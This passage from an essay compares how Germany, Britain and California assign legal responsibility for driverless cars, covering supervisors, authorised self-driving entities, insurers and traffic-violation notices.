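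This seems the most convincing reply to the responsibility gap, because it starts from what people owe the cyclist rather than what somebody knew about the software. A company that sends cars past cyclists for profit exposes the cyclists to a danger they didn't choose, and it can stop whenever it likes. It is fair to ask such a company to accept responsibility in advance, including for faults it couldn't have found. This reply also answers Woollard's question about who does what a driverless car does, using the sort of convention she thought people might need.

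The reply works better for compensation than for blame. The driver in *Maloney v. Rath* had to pay, though nobody would call her a bad person. Similarly, a company can owe a cyclist money, an explanation and a repair after an accident for which none of its employees deserves blame. That would serve most victims well. The reply also sensibly excludes robotaxi passengers, who have delegated no more than bus passengers have.

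### Germany: a supervisor with duties of their own

Lawmakers have mostly followed this division. They specify how the car must behave and place the duties on people or companies.

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules on dilemmas, including a ban on choosing between victims by personal features, attracted the most attention, but the tenth rule is more important for responsibility. When a system does the driving, this rule shifts accountability from the motorist to the system's manufacturers and operators, and to the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The rules were only advice, but some soon became law.

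Germany's law on autonomous driving has been in force since 28 July 2021, and a 2022 ordinance added technical detail. The law allows driverless cars in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The car must be able to obey traffic law by itself and have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law has no rule on whether the car may hit one person to save five.

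Three parties have duties. The keeper, who runs the vehicle, must maintain it, provide a technical supervisor and, under older rules that still apply, compensate victims even when not at fault. The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The manufacturer must assess risks, including hacking, and show that the car meets the requirements.

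If a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line and the car can go on only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to put itself in a safe state and suggest a way round to the supervisor. The supervisor may approve the suggestion only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. These conditions closely fit the January incident in Austin. A supervisor who approved a manoeuvre after a careless glance would be breaking their own legal duty, and the keeper would still have to compensate anyone hurt.

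### Britain: the careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in Great Britain in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the offence of careless driving, which a person commits by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

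The British standard is more demanding than Waymo's comparison with average drivers, who include the drunk and the distracted. Waymo judges its cars in particular situations against a computer model of an alert, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive alert and sober. British regulators will face the same difficulty. They may find it easier to apply the standard to conduct, by asking whether a careful driver would have done 17 mph beside the queue in Santa Monica.

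Under the Act, every self-driving car needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the car who may have to take over is called the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. A journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. Regulators can fine the companies or withdraw their authorisation. A company that hides safety information from regulators commits a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. This offence covers conduct like Cruise's reports to NHTSA.

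Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer normally pays victims before liability is settled, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Most of the 2024 Act still depends on further regulations. The government began collecting evidence for the safety principles in June 2025 and plans to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. It also decided to let companies apply to run small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services earlier than planned, from spring 2026.

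### California: notices without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't ticket it, because California issues traffic tickets to drivers and the car had no driver. Texas had avoided this problem with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the driving system as the operator when police enforce traffic rules, so Waymo could receive citations over the school buses in Austin.

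California's solution is a 2024 law that took effect on 1 July 2026. When a police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic rule, the officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether the company may keep operating. The notice itself carries no fine. An ordinary traffic fine would hardly matter to a company with thousands of cars, but restrictions on its permit could take the whole fleet off the road. The effect of the notices depends on whether the department acts on them, and there is little experience of that so far.

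Notices also record some incidents that crash statistics miss. California requires drivers to leave at least three feet (0.91 m) when overtaking a cyclist. If a driverless car passes at two feet without causing a crash, Waymo's table of injury crashes won't include it, but an officer who sees the pass can report it to the regulators who decide whether the company keeps its permit.
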